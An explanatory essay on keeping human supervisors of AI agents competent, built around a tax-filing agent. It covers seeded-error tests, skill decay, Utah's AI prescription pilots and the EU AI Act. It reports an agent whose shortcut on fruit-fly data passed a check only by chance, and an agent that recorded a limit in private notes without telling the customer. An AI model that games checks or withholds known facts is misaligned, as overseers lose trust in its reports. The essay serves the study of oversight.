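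A patient's history can change what an X-ray means. A cloudy patch on the lung is probably pus from pneumonia if the patient has had a persistent cough, but without the cough it is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a greater concern. Anyone could read the word "cough" in the notes, but it takes medical training to see why it matters.

The history reduced radiologists' average error by 4 percent. The AI's predictions did not reduce it, although the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists and the radiologists moved their answers toward its predictions. The predictions helped when the AI was confident, but made the readings worse when it was unsure.

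Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how a person combines two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(AI factor)

The AI factor is the number by which the AI's prediction should multiply the odds of disease, and b and d are the weights the person gives to each source. Someone who reasons perfectly gives both a weight of 1 and counts only what the AI adds to what they already know. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated its prediction as independent of that reading, although both were based on the same X-ray.

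Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of disease at 2 to 1. The AI's prediction, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by 4. If she treats it as independent of her own reading and gives it full weight, she arrives at 8 to 1, or 89 percent. But the AI's prediction is based largely on the same shadow, so it might multiply her odds by only 1.5, giving 3 to 1, or 75 percent. In the researchers' analysis, a person who only underweights the AI's predictions still gains from seeing them, but one who double counts the shared evidence can end up worse off than without them.

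The finance manager would also be double counting if he saw no refunds in the ledger and then treated the agent's summary, which is based on that ledger, as further evidence that there were none.

Overrides in these studies helped when they drew on a specific fact that the machine lacked and that mattered to the outcome, and did harm when people reacted to something vivid or irrelevant. All the participants were still in practice, so the studies can't show how much worse a deskilled person would do. They do suggest that asking supervisors for facts is safer than letting them change the result. Angelova and colleagues similarly propose feeding the facts that good judges use into the algorithm.

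### When an agent fills the gap itself

An agent that lacks a fact will often assume something and carry on, whereas a risk score just leaves the fact out. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) distinguishes a "task-valid" result, which meets the stated request, from a "user-valid" one, which also suits the person who asked. In its example, an agent finds a teacher a price that is correct under the stated constraints but wrong for needs the teacher never mentioned. Better agents will not remove this problem, because even an agent that always meets the stated request can miss an unstated need.

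People often leave a fact out because it seems too obvious to mention. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well agents do ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and off. The laboratory normally calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the group, but the agent used one fly to represent them all.

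By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the agent initially passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer on another set of flies.

A second task shows how small a missing fact can be. The agent had to label each frame of a video by whether a walking fly's leg was on the ground or in the air, using data that might pass between Python and MATLAB. Python numbers the first frame 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. If an agent overlooks this, every label shifts by one frame, but the program still runs and the graph still looks reasonable. To catch the error, a supervisor would have to know both conventions and suspect that the agent had mixed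 them up.

The laboratory also found it difficult to tell the agent everything in advance. Its researchers debated whether to give agents a minimal prompt, with little more than the goal and the data, or a maximal one that also set out the method and the file conventions. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt. But a minimal prompt made the agent's assumptions easier to see, because the agent had to supply more of the method itself. A maximal prompt requires the scientist to think of every important detail beforehand, which takes much of the effort that delegation was meant to save.

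Passi and Singh observed people who build tests for agents. These people were practising experts and had time to study records of each run. A former biologist might remember to average each fly separately, since that is a basic habit of the field, but could easily miss the frame numbering.

### Losing the connection and losing the position

Suppose the manager releases October's returns without mentioning the warehouse. There are two very different ways this could happen.

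He may have sat through the meeting about the lease but, because of deskilling, not connected the lease with sales tax, like the pilots who noticed a strange reading but couldn't diagnose it. His memory may also be uneven. He might immediately recognize that a new warehouse matters, because he once dealt with one, but not that it matters when the firm hires a salesperson who works from home in another state, which can also create an obligation to collect tax there.

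Or nobody may have told him about the lease. When he prepared the returns, he had to call the sales team about odd invoices and read letters from the state tax agencies, and he picked up other news that way. The agent now takes its figures straight from the ledger, so he has no reason to call, and his colleagues may have stopped thinking of him as someone who needs to know. He could remember every tax rule he learned and still approve the wrong returns, because he no longer hears the news he used to pick up.

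This second loss affects an expert as much as anyone. Bainbridge's operators could rebuild their working picture from the control room displays, but the manager can't find the lease by studying the ledger. Nobody has entered the facts he needs, so someone has to tell him.

The call workers in Allegheny County could still notice information missing from the score because they continued to take the reports by telephone. If the county had sent every call to an automated system and shown workers only the score, even the most skilled workers could have added little.

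The two losses need different remedies. A manager who no longer hears the news needs to be on the list for news of leases, refunds and letters from tax agencies, or to spend ten minutes a month with the head of sales. A refresher course in tax law would not help him. A manager who hears the news but no longer sees its relevance needs someone to ask him the right questions, because he could attend every meeting and still not raise what he heard.

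### Asking about each assumption

The agent can ask some of those questions itself. Before it files a return, it can list what it took for granted and ask the manager whether each item is true. In the tax office, the procedure might go like this:

1. Before he sees the agent's list, the manager writes down anything unusual that has happened at the firm that month.
2. The agent lists its assumptions as plain questions, and explains how a different answer would change the return.
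3. The manager answers "yes", "no" or "I don't know".
4. Each "I don't know" goes to a named colleague who is likely to know.
5. If an answer contradicts an assumption, the agent revises the return, and someone who still prepares returns checks the change.

| What the agent assumed | What it asks | Who else would know |
|---|---|---|
| The firm has premises in nine states only | Has the firm leased, bought or stored anything in a new state? | Whoever signs the leases |
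| Every invoice in the ledger still stands | Has a customer returned goods, refused to pay or been promised a refund? | The head of sales |
| Exempt customers still qualify | Has an exempt customer closed, changed hands or changed its business? | The salesperson for that customer |

Because the agent asks the questions, he doesn't have to do the second step himself. The agent has asked about leases, so he doesn't need to remember that a lease can create a tax obligation. He only has to know whether there is a lease. With the fifth step, he also doesn't make the adjustment himself, which is the part the judges and the radiologists got wrong.

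Some evidence suggests that people can use such a list. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a trial of an interface that showed users the requirements and assumptions behind an agent's work. Three participants disagreed with some assumptions and would have changed them to suit their own standards. Others wanted more detail, and two worried that something was missing when the list was short or empty. The trial was small and did not test whether a list helps people think of a fact the agent lacks.

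Those two participants had good reason to worry, because an agent can list only the assumptions it recognizes. *The Severance Problem* (2026) points out that AI models ask only about missing information they have already identified as relevant. If the agent has never considered that an employee working from home could matter, it won't ask whether anyone does, and the manager may read its silence as reassurance.

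Giving the agent more background may make the list worse. In the same paper's experiments, every model tested named fewer missing factors when it had a memory of facts about the user. Assistants with memory also made things up more often, in 3.7 to 11.7 percent of cases compared with 1 percent for those without. These experiments concerned people's personal lives, so the figures may not carry over to a firm's accounts. But an agent that has worked for the firm for two years could plausibly ask fewer questions because it has so much on file.

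The paper's solution is to give the assistant a fixed scheme of the kinds of things it might not know. Similarly, the firm could have an outside accountant write questions about premises, staff, refunds, new products and letters from tax agencies, which the agent must ask every month. These would cover matters the agent overlooks, unless the accountant overlooks them too. The manager has another chance to catch those when he writes his own notes in the first step. He should write them before he reads any questions, because a list tends to draw a reader's attention to what is on it.

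An agent may also notice something important and not pass it on. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes a shop's agent handling a customer who wanted to cancel one item, although the system could only cancel the whole order. When the agent had to write private notes before acting, it recorded this limit in the notes but did not tell the customer, who confirmed the cancellation without knowing about it. When the agent did not have to write notes, it told the customer. The list of assumptions should therefore draw on the agent's working notes as well as its final summary.

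The manager's answers can be wrong too. If he is no longer in a position to know about refunds, he may answer "no" to a question about them just because he hasn't heard of any. Letting him answer "I don't know" helps only if he does so, so it may be safer to send some questions directly to the colleague who would know. And if the agent asks forty questions a month, the manager will probably start answering them as carelessly as people approve permission requests, so the list should leave out assumptions that would barely change the tax.

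Showing the manager alternatives might bring out some facts that questions miss. *Agentic Path Maps* proposes a display that lets users review other paths the agent could have taken, after it has finished. The manager might answer "no" to an abstract question about refunds, but remember a conversation with the head of sales when he sees two versions of the return, one with a large order and one without.

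### A dispute that the agent has not heard about

In October, a hotel buys ovens from the firm for $40,000 in a state with a 6 percent tax rate. The agent includes the sale in the return, with $2,400 in tax. But some of the ovens arrived damaged, and the hotel refuses to pay. On October 28, the head of sales agreed by telephone to take back $15,000 worth of ovens and refund that part of the price with its tax, but nobody has entered the agreement in the ledger.

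The return is consistent with everything the agent can see. If the manager has not spoken to the head of sales, it is also consistent with everything he can see, and even expert tax knowledge would not show him what is missing. He could find out by asking about refunds, if the question reaches the head of sales.

Even if the manager knows about the dispute, he may see it as a matter for the sales team and not realize that a refund can reduce the tax. But he will probably mention it if the agent asks whether any customer has returned goods or been promised a refund.

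He might then remove too much tax. The hotel's manager has been shouting at people on the telephone all week, so he doubts the whole order and tells the agent to leave it out. That removes the full $2,400 in tax. If the refund counts in October, the firm still owes 6 percent of the remaining $25,000, or $1,500, and the return is short by that amount. If the state lets a seller deduct a refund only in the month it is paid, and the firm pays this one in November, the October return was right before he changed it, and the firm should take the $900 off the next one.

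The manager may no longer know whether tax law puts the refund in October or November. He can still report which order it was, what the head of sales promised and when, and whether the firm has paid. He should hold the tax return until someone who knows the state's rule has used those facts to work out the tax.

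## Testing a supervisor and deciding what to leave with them

Nobody can tell from the finance manager's approvals how much skill he has left. If he approves nearly every return, the agent may be good or he may have stopped looking. The firm can find out by giving him work in which somebody else already knows where the faults are. Gan and Gan describe how to run such a test and how to use the result to work out how much skill an organization needs to keep. Their procedure relies on established methods, but nobody has yet validated it as a whole. In the tax office, it would go like this:

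1. Name the fault. The firm picks one kind of error, such as a sale in the wrong tax category, and writes down what information the manager would have when looking for it.
2. Plant errors. An accountant who still prepares returns checks a set of past sales, leaves some of them clean and puts the fault into the rest. These seeded errors are needed because real ones are usually too rare to fill a test.
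3. Test the manager with his usual aid, such as an AI critic, and again without it, on sales he has not seen before.
4. Compute d′ from his hit rate and his false-alarm rate.
5. Compare it with a target that the firm chose beforehand.
6. Repeat the test with new cases after some months, and record how much unaided work he did in between.

Suppose the accountant prepares 200 sales, 100 of them with a planted error. Working alone, the manager rejects 40 of the faulty sales and 5 of the clean ones:

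d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.05) = −0.253 + 1.645 ≈ 1.39

The firm wants him to catch 90 percent of such errors at the same false-alarm rate, which requires

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.282 + 1.645 ≈ 2.93.

He falls far short of the target. Even a manager who met this demanding target would have extra work. If 20 of a month's 2,000 sales were in the wrong category, that manager would find 18 of them but would also query 99 (5 percent) of the 1,980 correctly categorized sales.

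### What the test can show

With 100 faulty and 100 clean cases, Gan and Gan put the standard error of d′ at about 0.25. The manager's true d′ could therefore be between about 0.9 and 1.9. Even 1.9 is far below 2.93, so the test is large enough to show that he fails.

This test is too small to track a slow decline. The difference between two scores has a standard error of about 0.35, so a drop from 1.4 in spring to 0.9 in autumn could easily be chance. The test also can't separate a supervisor just above the target from one just below it. Adding clean cases helps most, because they cause most of the uncertainty when false alarms are rare. With 400 of them, the standard error of a single score falls to about 0.16. A small firm might manage only 20 cases of each kind, which would raise it to roughly 0.55. A score of 1.39 would then fit a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.5.

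A good score is evidence only about the kinds of error that the accountant planted. If she didn't include a resale certificate from a restaurant that bought an oven for its own kitchen, the firm still doesn't know whether he would notice one. The test cases also have to resemble the ones he would face if his aid failed. For example, an AI critic might fail because the firm has started selling something new, leaving him to judge unfamiliar sales without help. The formula also assumes that faulty and sound sales vary equally in how suspicious they look to him. If they don't, the firm should use a different index.

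A person who knows he is being tested, and who finds an error in every second sale, will look harder than he does during ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also planting known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's everyday output. If the manager catches 40 percent of miscategorized sales in the test but only 15 percent of those planted in everyday output, the gap is probably due to inattention or deference, which a refresher course would not fix.

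Canaries have their own drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the results in performance reviews. People may also learn to hunt for canaries instead of reading the work. Somebody also has to remove every missed canary before the agent files the return.

### Separating the person from the aid

Testing the manager both with and without the critic shows what the critic adds. In the model that Gan and Gan use, independent sources of evidence add up in d′ squared. The manager's unaided score contributes 1.39², or about 1.94. Suppose the critic, scored alone on the same kind of cases, flags 78 of 100 faulty sales and 5 of 100 clean ones. Its d′ is about 2.42, which contributes 5.84. A manager who made full use of both would have

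d′ = √(1.94 + 5.84) ≈ 2.79

and would catch about 87 percent of the errors. If he catches only 80 percent with the critic's help, he is adding very little to what it finds by itself. He may be deferring to it, or the two of them may be missing the same errors. With 100 cases of each kind, a gap this small could also be chance, so the firm should repeat the test before drawing a conclusion.

Scoring the critic alone is also useful because a drop in its score on fresh cases from one test to the next shows that it has become less reliable, even if it still produces reports and nobody has announced a fault.

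### How a better checker can leave a weaker reserve

If the automated critic becomes excellent, the manager's own skill matters less in an ordinary month, and the firm has less reason to pay to maintain that skill. But if the critic fails, the firm has only its reserve, which is its people's ability to check work without the critic.

Gan and Gan modeled this choice mathematically. An organization has human reviewers and an automated checker that sometimes stops working for a while. In each period, the organization decides how much to spend on practice and training, knowing that some skill will fade, and tries to minimize the combined cost of practice, training and missed errors. It pays for all the harm itself, so the results don't come from carelessness or from pushing costs onto other people.

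| Automated checker | Human skill kept, in units of d′² | Errors caught while the checker works | Errors caught when it first fails | Errors caught ten periods into the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a model, not from measurements of a real organization. Gan and Gan chose its settings for illustration, including a 5 percent false-alarm rate and a loss of 15 percent of skill per period.

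The table is calculated with the same addition of squares. People with no training for the task contribute 0.25 to the sum, the weak checker contributes 2.25 and the strong one contributes 16. With the weak checker, the organization keeps a skill of 5.12, so its d′ is √(0.25 + 5.12 + 2.25), or 2.76. If it let its skill fall to 0.48, its d′ would fall to 1.73 and it would catch only 53 percent of errors, so the skill is worth maintaining. With the strong checker, keeping a skill of 5.12 would raise detection only from 99.3 to 99.9 percent, so the organization lets its skill fall to 0.48. When the strong checker fails, the organization's d′ is √(0.25 + 0.48), or 0.85, and it catches 21.5 percent of errors, compared with about 13 percent for people with no training for the task.

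The strong checker is still better on average. Over a long run that includes checker failures, its owner misses 8.8 percent of errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the owner of the weak one. During failures alone, the strong checker's owner misses more, 41.3 percent compared with 23.0 percent. The average is unreliable if errors tend to occur when the checker is down, as they would if one software update both broke the checker and corrupted the tax rates.

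An organization can protect itself by requiring that people always be able to catch at least half of the errors unaided. In the model, this rule adds nothing to the costs of organizations with the weak or medium checker, and about 15 percent to the costs of those with the strong one.

The main result depends on the checker replacing human skill, but some tools make skill more valuable. A critic that quotes the relevant tax rule, for example, may be most useful to someone who can interpret it, so a better critic could be a reason to train people more. There is no direct evidence yet for the whole sequence, in which a better checker reduces practice and less practice weakens detection. The two colonoscopy studies come closest, and they disagree. Gan and Gan propose introducing a checking tool to teams in random order and testing everyone's unaided detection over time, but nobody has run that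 experiment.

### Why retraining comes too late

A firm that has let its skill go may plan to retrain people once the checker fails. Gan and Gan use a simple calculation to show what such a plan leaves uncovered. Suppose the firm needs a skill level of 1, its people lose 10 percent of their skill each period, and new training takes four periods to have any effect. If it starts at exactly 1, its skill falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729, so it is below the requirement for three periods in a row. To have enough in the last of those periods, it must start with

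1 / 0.9³ ≈ 1.372.

By the same calculation, if the manager can catch 90 percent of miscategorized sales at the start when the critic fails, at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, he will catch only about 81 percent by the fourth period. To still catch 90 percent then, he must start at about 96 percent.

The loss rate and the four-period delay are also invented. A firm could estimate its loss rate by retesting people, and its delay from how long past trainees took to become competent. It can hold a smaller reserve if it has trainees who are about to qualify, if outside help can come sooner, or if doing the work by hand during the failure restores people's skill.

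Being stricter can close part of the gap immediately. In the model, when the checker first fails, the organization with the strong checker catches 50.6 percent of errors instead of 21.5 percent if it accepts a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. At that rate, the manager, with his d′ of 1.39, would catch about 71 percent instead of 40 percent. To catch 90 percent, he would also have to reject about 46 percent of the sound sales. This works only if someone more skilled can review what he rejects. If he has to recheck the rejected sales himself, he will be no better at telling the faulty ones from the sound ones than before.

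### When a judgment fails its test

The manager has failed the test on classifying sales, so the firm has to change something. The obvious remedy for deskilling is to have him practice again. He could prepare a different state's return by hand each month, before he sees the agent's version, and cover all nine states in nine months. Old returns would do for this. Gan and Gan cite a medical education review by McGaghie and colleagues, in which simulation with deliberate practice worked better than traditional clinical training for specific skills. The firm will have to test him again to find out whether one return a month is enough.

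Changing the question the manager has to answer can work sooner. At present he has to decide how a state treats each of 2,000 sales. The difficult part is a much smaller set of legal questions, such as whether each state taxes delivery, installation and repairs. Across nine states, those three questions require 27 rulings. If the accountant writes them down, the manager only has to check whether the agent applied the right ruling to each sale, which takes much less knowledge of tax law. He would still need to recognize a sale that none of the rulings cover.

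The firm could also give the whole judgment to someone who still has the skill. That person needs testing too, since the people with teaching experience who reviewed an AI's grading caught only 44 percent of planted errors. The accountant will keep her skill only as long as she keeps preparing returns. If she moves to reviewing agents' returns for all her clients, she will be in the manager's position within a few years.

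The firm can also add an independent check, such as a second AI model, but this adds little if the check misses the same errors as the manager. Gan and Gan give the example of a reviewer and a model that rely on the same incorrect reference material. The firm can measure this overlap by giving the manager and the check the same seeded cases and counting the errors that neither catches.

The remaining choice is to delay the action or forbid it. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that actions nobody can undo, such as making a financial trade or deleting a database, call for stricter control than actions like drafting an email. A delay is useful only if something will change in the meantime, such as the accountant returning on Monday. Otherwise, the firm can forbid the agent from taking the action. For example, it might have a person handle every registration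 with a new tax authority, because these are rare.

### Minimum practice for reactor operators and pilots

Reactor operators and airline pilots already have to meet minimum practice requirements. A licensed reactor operator in the United States keeps active status by working at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts in each calendar quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours of supervised work before resuming active status. Every operator also takes an operating test each year and practices certain abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary. An airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the past 90 days.

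The evidence for such rules is reasonable but indirect. Gan and Gan cite Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted how well a pilot flew a precision approach by hand. It was a better predictor than total flight experience or time since flight school. But the researchers didn't assign the pilots different amounts of practice, so those who flew more by hand may have differed in other ways. The study also doesn't show that three landings in 90 days is the right number.

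Practice rules can also cover the wrong skills. Three takeoffs and landings would not have helped the airline pilots who had forgotten how to navigate by radio beacon. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later a government auditor found that the agency was not well placed to determine how often pilots were doing so.

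Gan and Gan suggest adopting three parts of the reactor rules for human checkers: a minimum amount of unaided checking, a regular unaided test, and supervised work for anyone who falls below the minimum. They would set the minimum by how many errors people need to catch, not by hours. Preparing one return a month would therefore be enough for the manager only if he then passed the seeded test.

### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

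Utah is trying a different approach, reducing human review as an AI system builds a record. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot there with an AI that prescribes acne creams and other topical treatments to adults. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the AI can choose only from preapproved treatments, and the pilot excludes severe acne.

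ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages. In the first, which covers 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second, with up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews each one afterward. In the third, a physician reviews a 10 percent sample each month and every case that involves a side effect or that the AI refers to a person. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95 percent agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

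These conditions test the AI on the assumption that the physicians' judgment is reliable. Suppose 5 percent of the AI's prescriptions are wrong. If a physician approves everything without reading it, they agree with the AI every time, and the AI meets the target. If a physician catches 40 percent of the wrong prescriptions and rejects 5 percent of the right ones, they agree only 93 percent of the time, and the AI fails. Having two physicians review independently makes careless approval less likely in the first stage. Some seeded errors would show whether it was happening.

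An agreement rate also depends on how it is counted. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports early results from another Utah pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the AI's recommended renewals. When they wanted more information, a second physician looked at the case, and at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases. Only the second figure would meet the acne pilot's 95 percent target. The sample was small, and the physicians who produced these results work for Doctronic.

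After about three months of the renewal pilot, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. But a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every renewal then, so the lack of reported incidents is not evidence that the later stages are safe.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that staged designs can turn continuous human review into occasional review. Occasional review does miss rare faults. If the AI issues 500 prescriptions a month and one in 200 is wrong, a random sample of 50 has only about a 22 percent chance of including a wrong one. But continuous review is not clearly better if people stop reading, as most of Anthropic's testers seem to have done when they approved a dangerous command. A physician who reads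 50 prescriptions carefully may find more errors than one who approves all 500 without really reading them. For a tax office, the most useful part of Utah's design is that the conditions for reducing review are set before anyone has grown used to trusting the agent.

### The EU AI Act and proposals for agents

The EU's AI Act addresses human supervisors only in general terms. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's outputs, disregard or reverse them, and stay alert to automation bias. Article 26 requires oversight to be assigned to competent people, but the Act does not specify how to verify their competence for periods when an automated check is down.

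The law may impose duties that people can't fulfill. The duty to stay alert to automation bias looks especially weak as a safeguard, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevent that bias. The duty in Article 26 is more promising, since an organization could use a seeded test to show that its overseers are competent. The Act would not apply to a US firm's state tax returns, but the manager's employer could still ask how it would know if he had lost his competence, a question Article 26 leaves open.

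Mitchell and colleagues propose much more specific measures for overseeing agents. The supervisor records his own answer before he sees the agent's. The agent stops for explicit verification before a consequential step. The organization schedules breaks, moves people between aided and unaided work, and has them regularly do the task without AI. It also doesn't assign oversight to anyone who benefits from approval. In the tax office, that would rule out a manager whose bonus depends on closing the books early.

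These proposals rest mostly on research into AI advice and older automation, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test them together on people who supervise agents. They describe a few as new, such as tracking whether a reviewer asks for more information when the stakes rise. They also note early evidence that people tend to dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance, so supervisors may try to bypass them.

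Asking a supervisor at important moments what evidence would change his mind works less well as his skill fades. The manager, for example, can't give a useful answer about delivery charges if he has forgotten that some states exempt them. Breaks, planted errors and later audits still work, because they don't depend on his judgment at the moment of approval.

### Who decides what in the tax office

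The firm can now divide the four judgments. The manager keeps the parts he can answer from a record, his own instructions or what he has heard, and the accountant takes the parts that require current knowledge of tax law.

| Judgment | What the manager decides | What the firm moves elsewhere | How the firm tests the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the work correct? | Whether rates, totals and payments match their sources, and whether the agent applied the written rulings | The accountant writes the 27 rulings and decides how to treat any new kind of sale | Past sales with the wrong category planted in some of them |
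| Does it follow the rules? | Clauses that a record can settle, such as whether a certificate is on file | The bank enforces the two signatures, and the accountant judges unusual claims and reasonable care | Copies of old files with expired or missing certificates |
| Is the action within scope? | Whether he asked for it, once he has a plain description | The accountant explains unfamiliar forms, and the bank blocks payments to anyone except the nine states | Requests that break instructions he wrote down beforehand |
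| Does the agent lack a fact that matters? | What he has seen or heard that month | The head of sales and the person who signs leases answer their own questions, and the accountant works out the effect on the tax | A quarterly comparison of what people reported with what later turned up |

Correctness changes the most. Suppose that after a month with the rulings beside him, the manager takes a new test and rejects 92 of 100 faulty sales and 5 of 100 clean ones. His d′ is now about 3.05, above the target of 2.93. But the standard error is nearly 0.3, so his true d′ could be as low as 2.5, which would mean catching about 80 percent of faulty sales. The firm should keep the accountant's review of a few finished returns until a second test confirms the result. That test should include some sales that none of the rulings cover, because he has to recognize those himself and pass them on.

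For written rules, the manager keeps his checklist and the accountant keeps the policy up to date. If the manager misses planted certificates that anyone could see were out of date, more tax training is unlikely to help. The firm should have software compare the dates and leave him the cases it can't settle.

The supervisor keeps more responsibility for judging whether a request is within the agent's scope than for any other judgment, but he still has to pass a test. He first writes down what the agent may do. A colleague then mixes requests that break those instructions with ordinary ones, such as a payment from the payroll account among payments from the operating account. If the supervisor approves requests that break the instructions, the colleague can explain them or repeat them when he is rested. If the explanation helps, he needs clearer descriptions, and if rest helps, he needs fewer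 requests. Whatever his score, the agent may not register the firm anywhere, because that action is rare and hard to reverse.

The firm can't easily plant a missing fact, because the manager would have to hear about a made-up lease or refund. Instead, it can review each quarter's leases, refunds and letters that turned out to affect the tax. The hit rate is the share that someone reported before the agent filed. For each one that nobody reported, the firm should ask whether the manager had heard about it, because the remedy depends on the answer.

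The arrangement's weak point is its reliance on the accountant, who may be on holiday when the firm starts selling maintenance contracts. None of the 27 rulings cover these contracts, and the firm can't train the manager before the deadline, so it should arrange for a second accountant in advance. If neither accountant is available, the manager holds the return for as long as the deadline allows. He can then have the agent treat the contracts as taxable and mark the return for review, because the firm can probably recover an overpayment later, while an underpayment may bring penalties.
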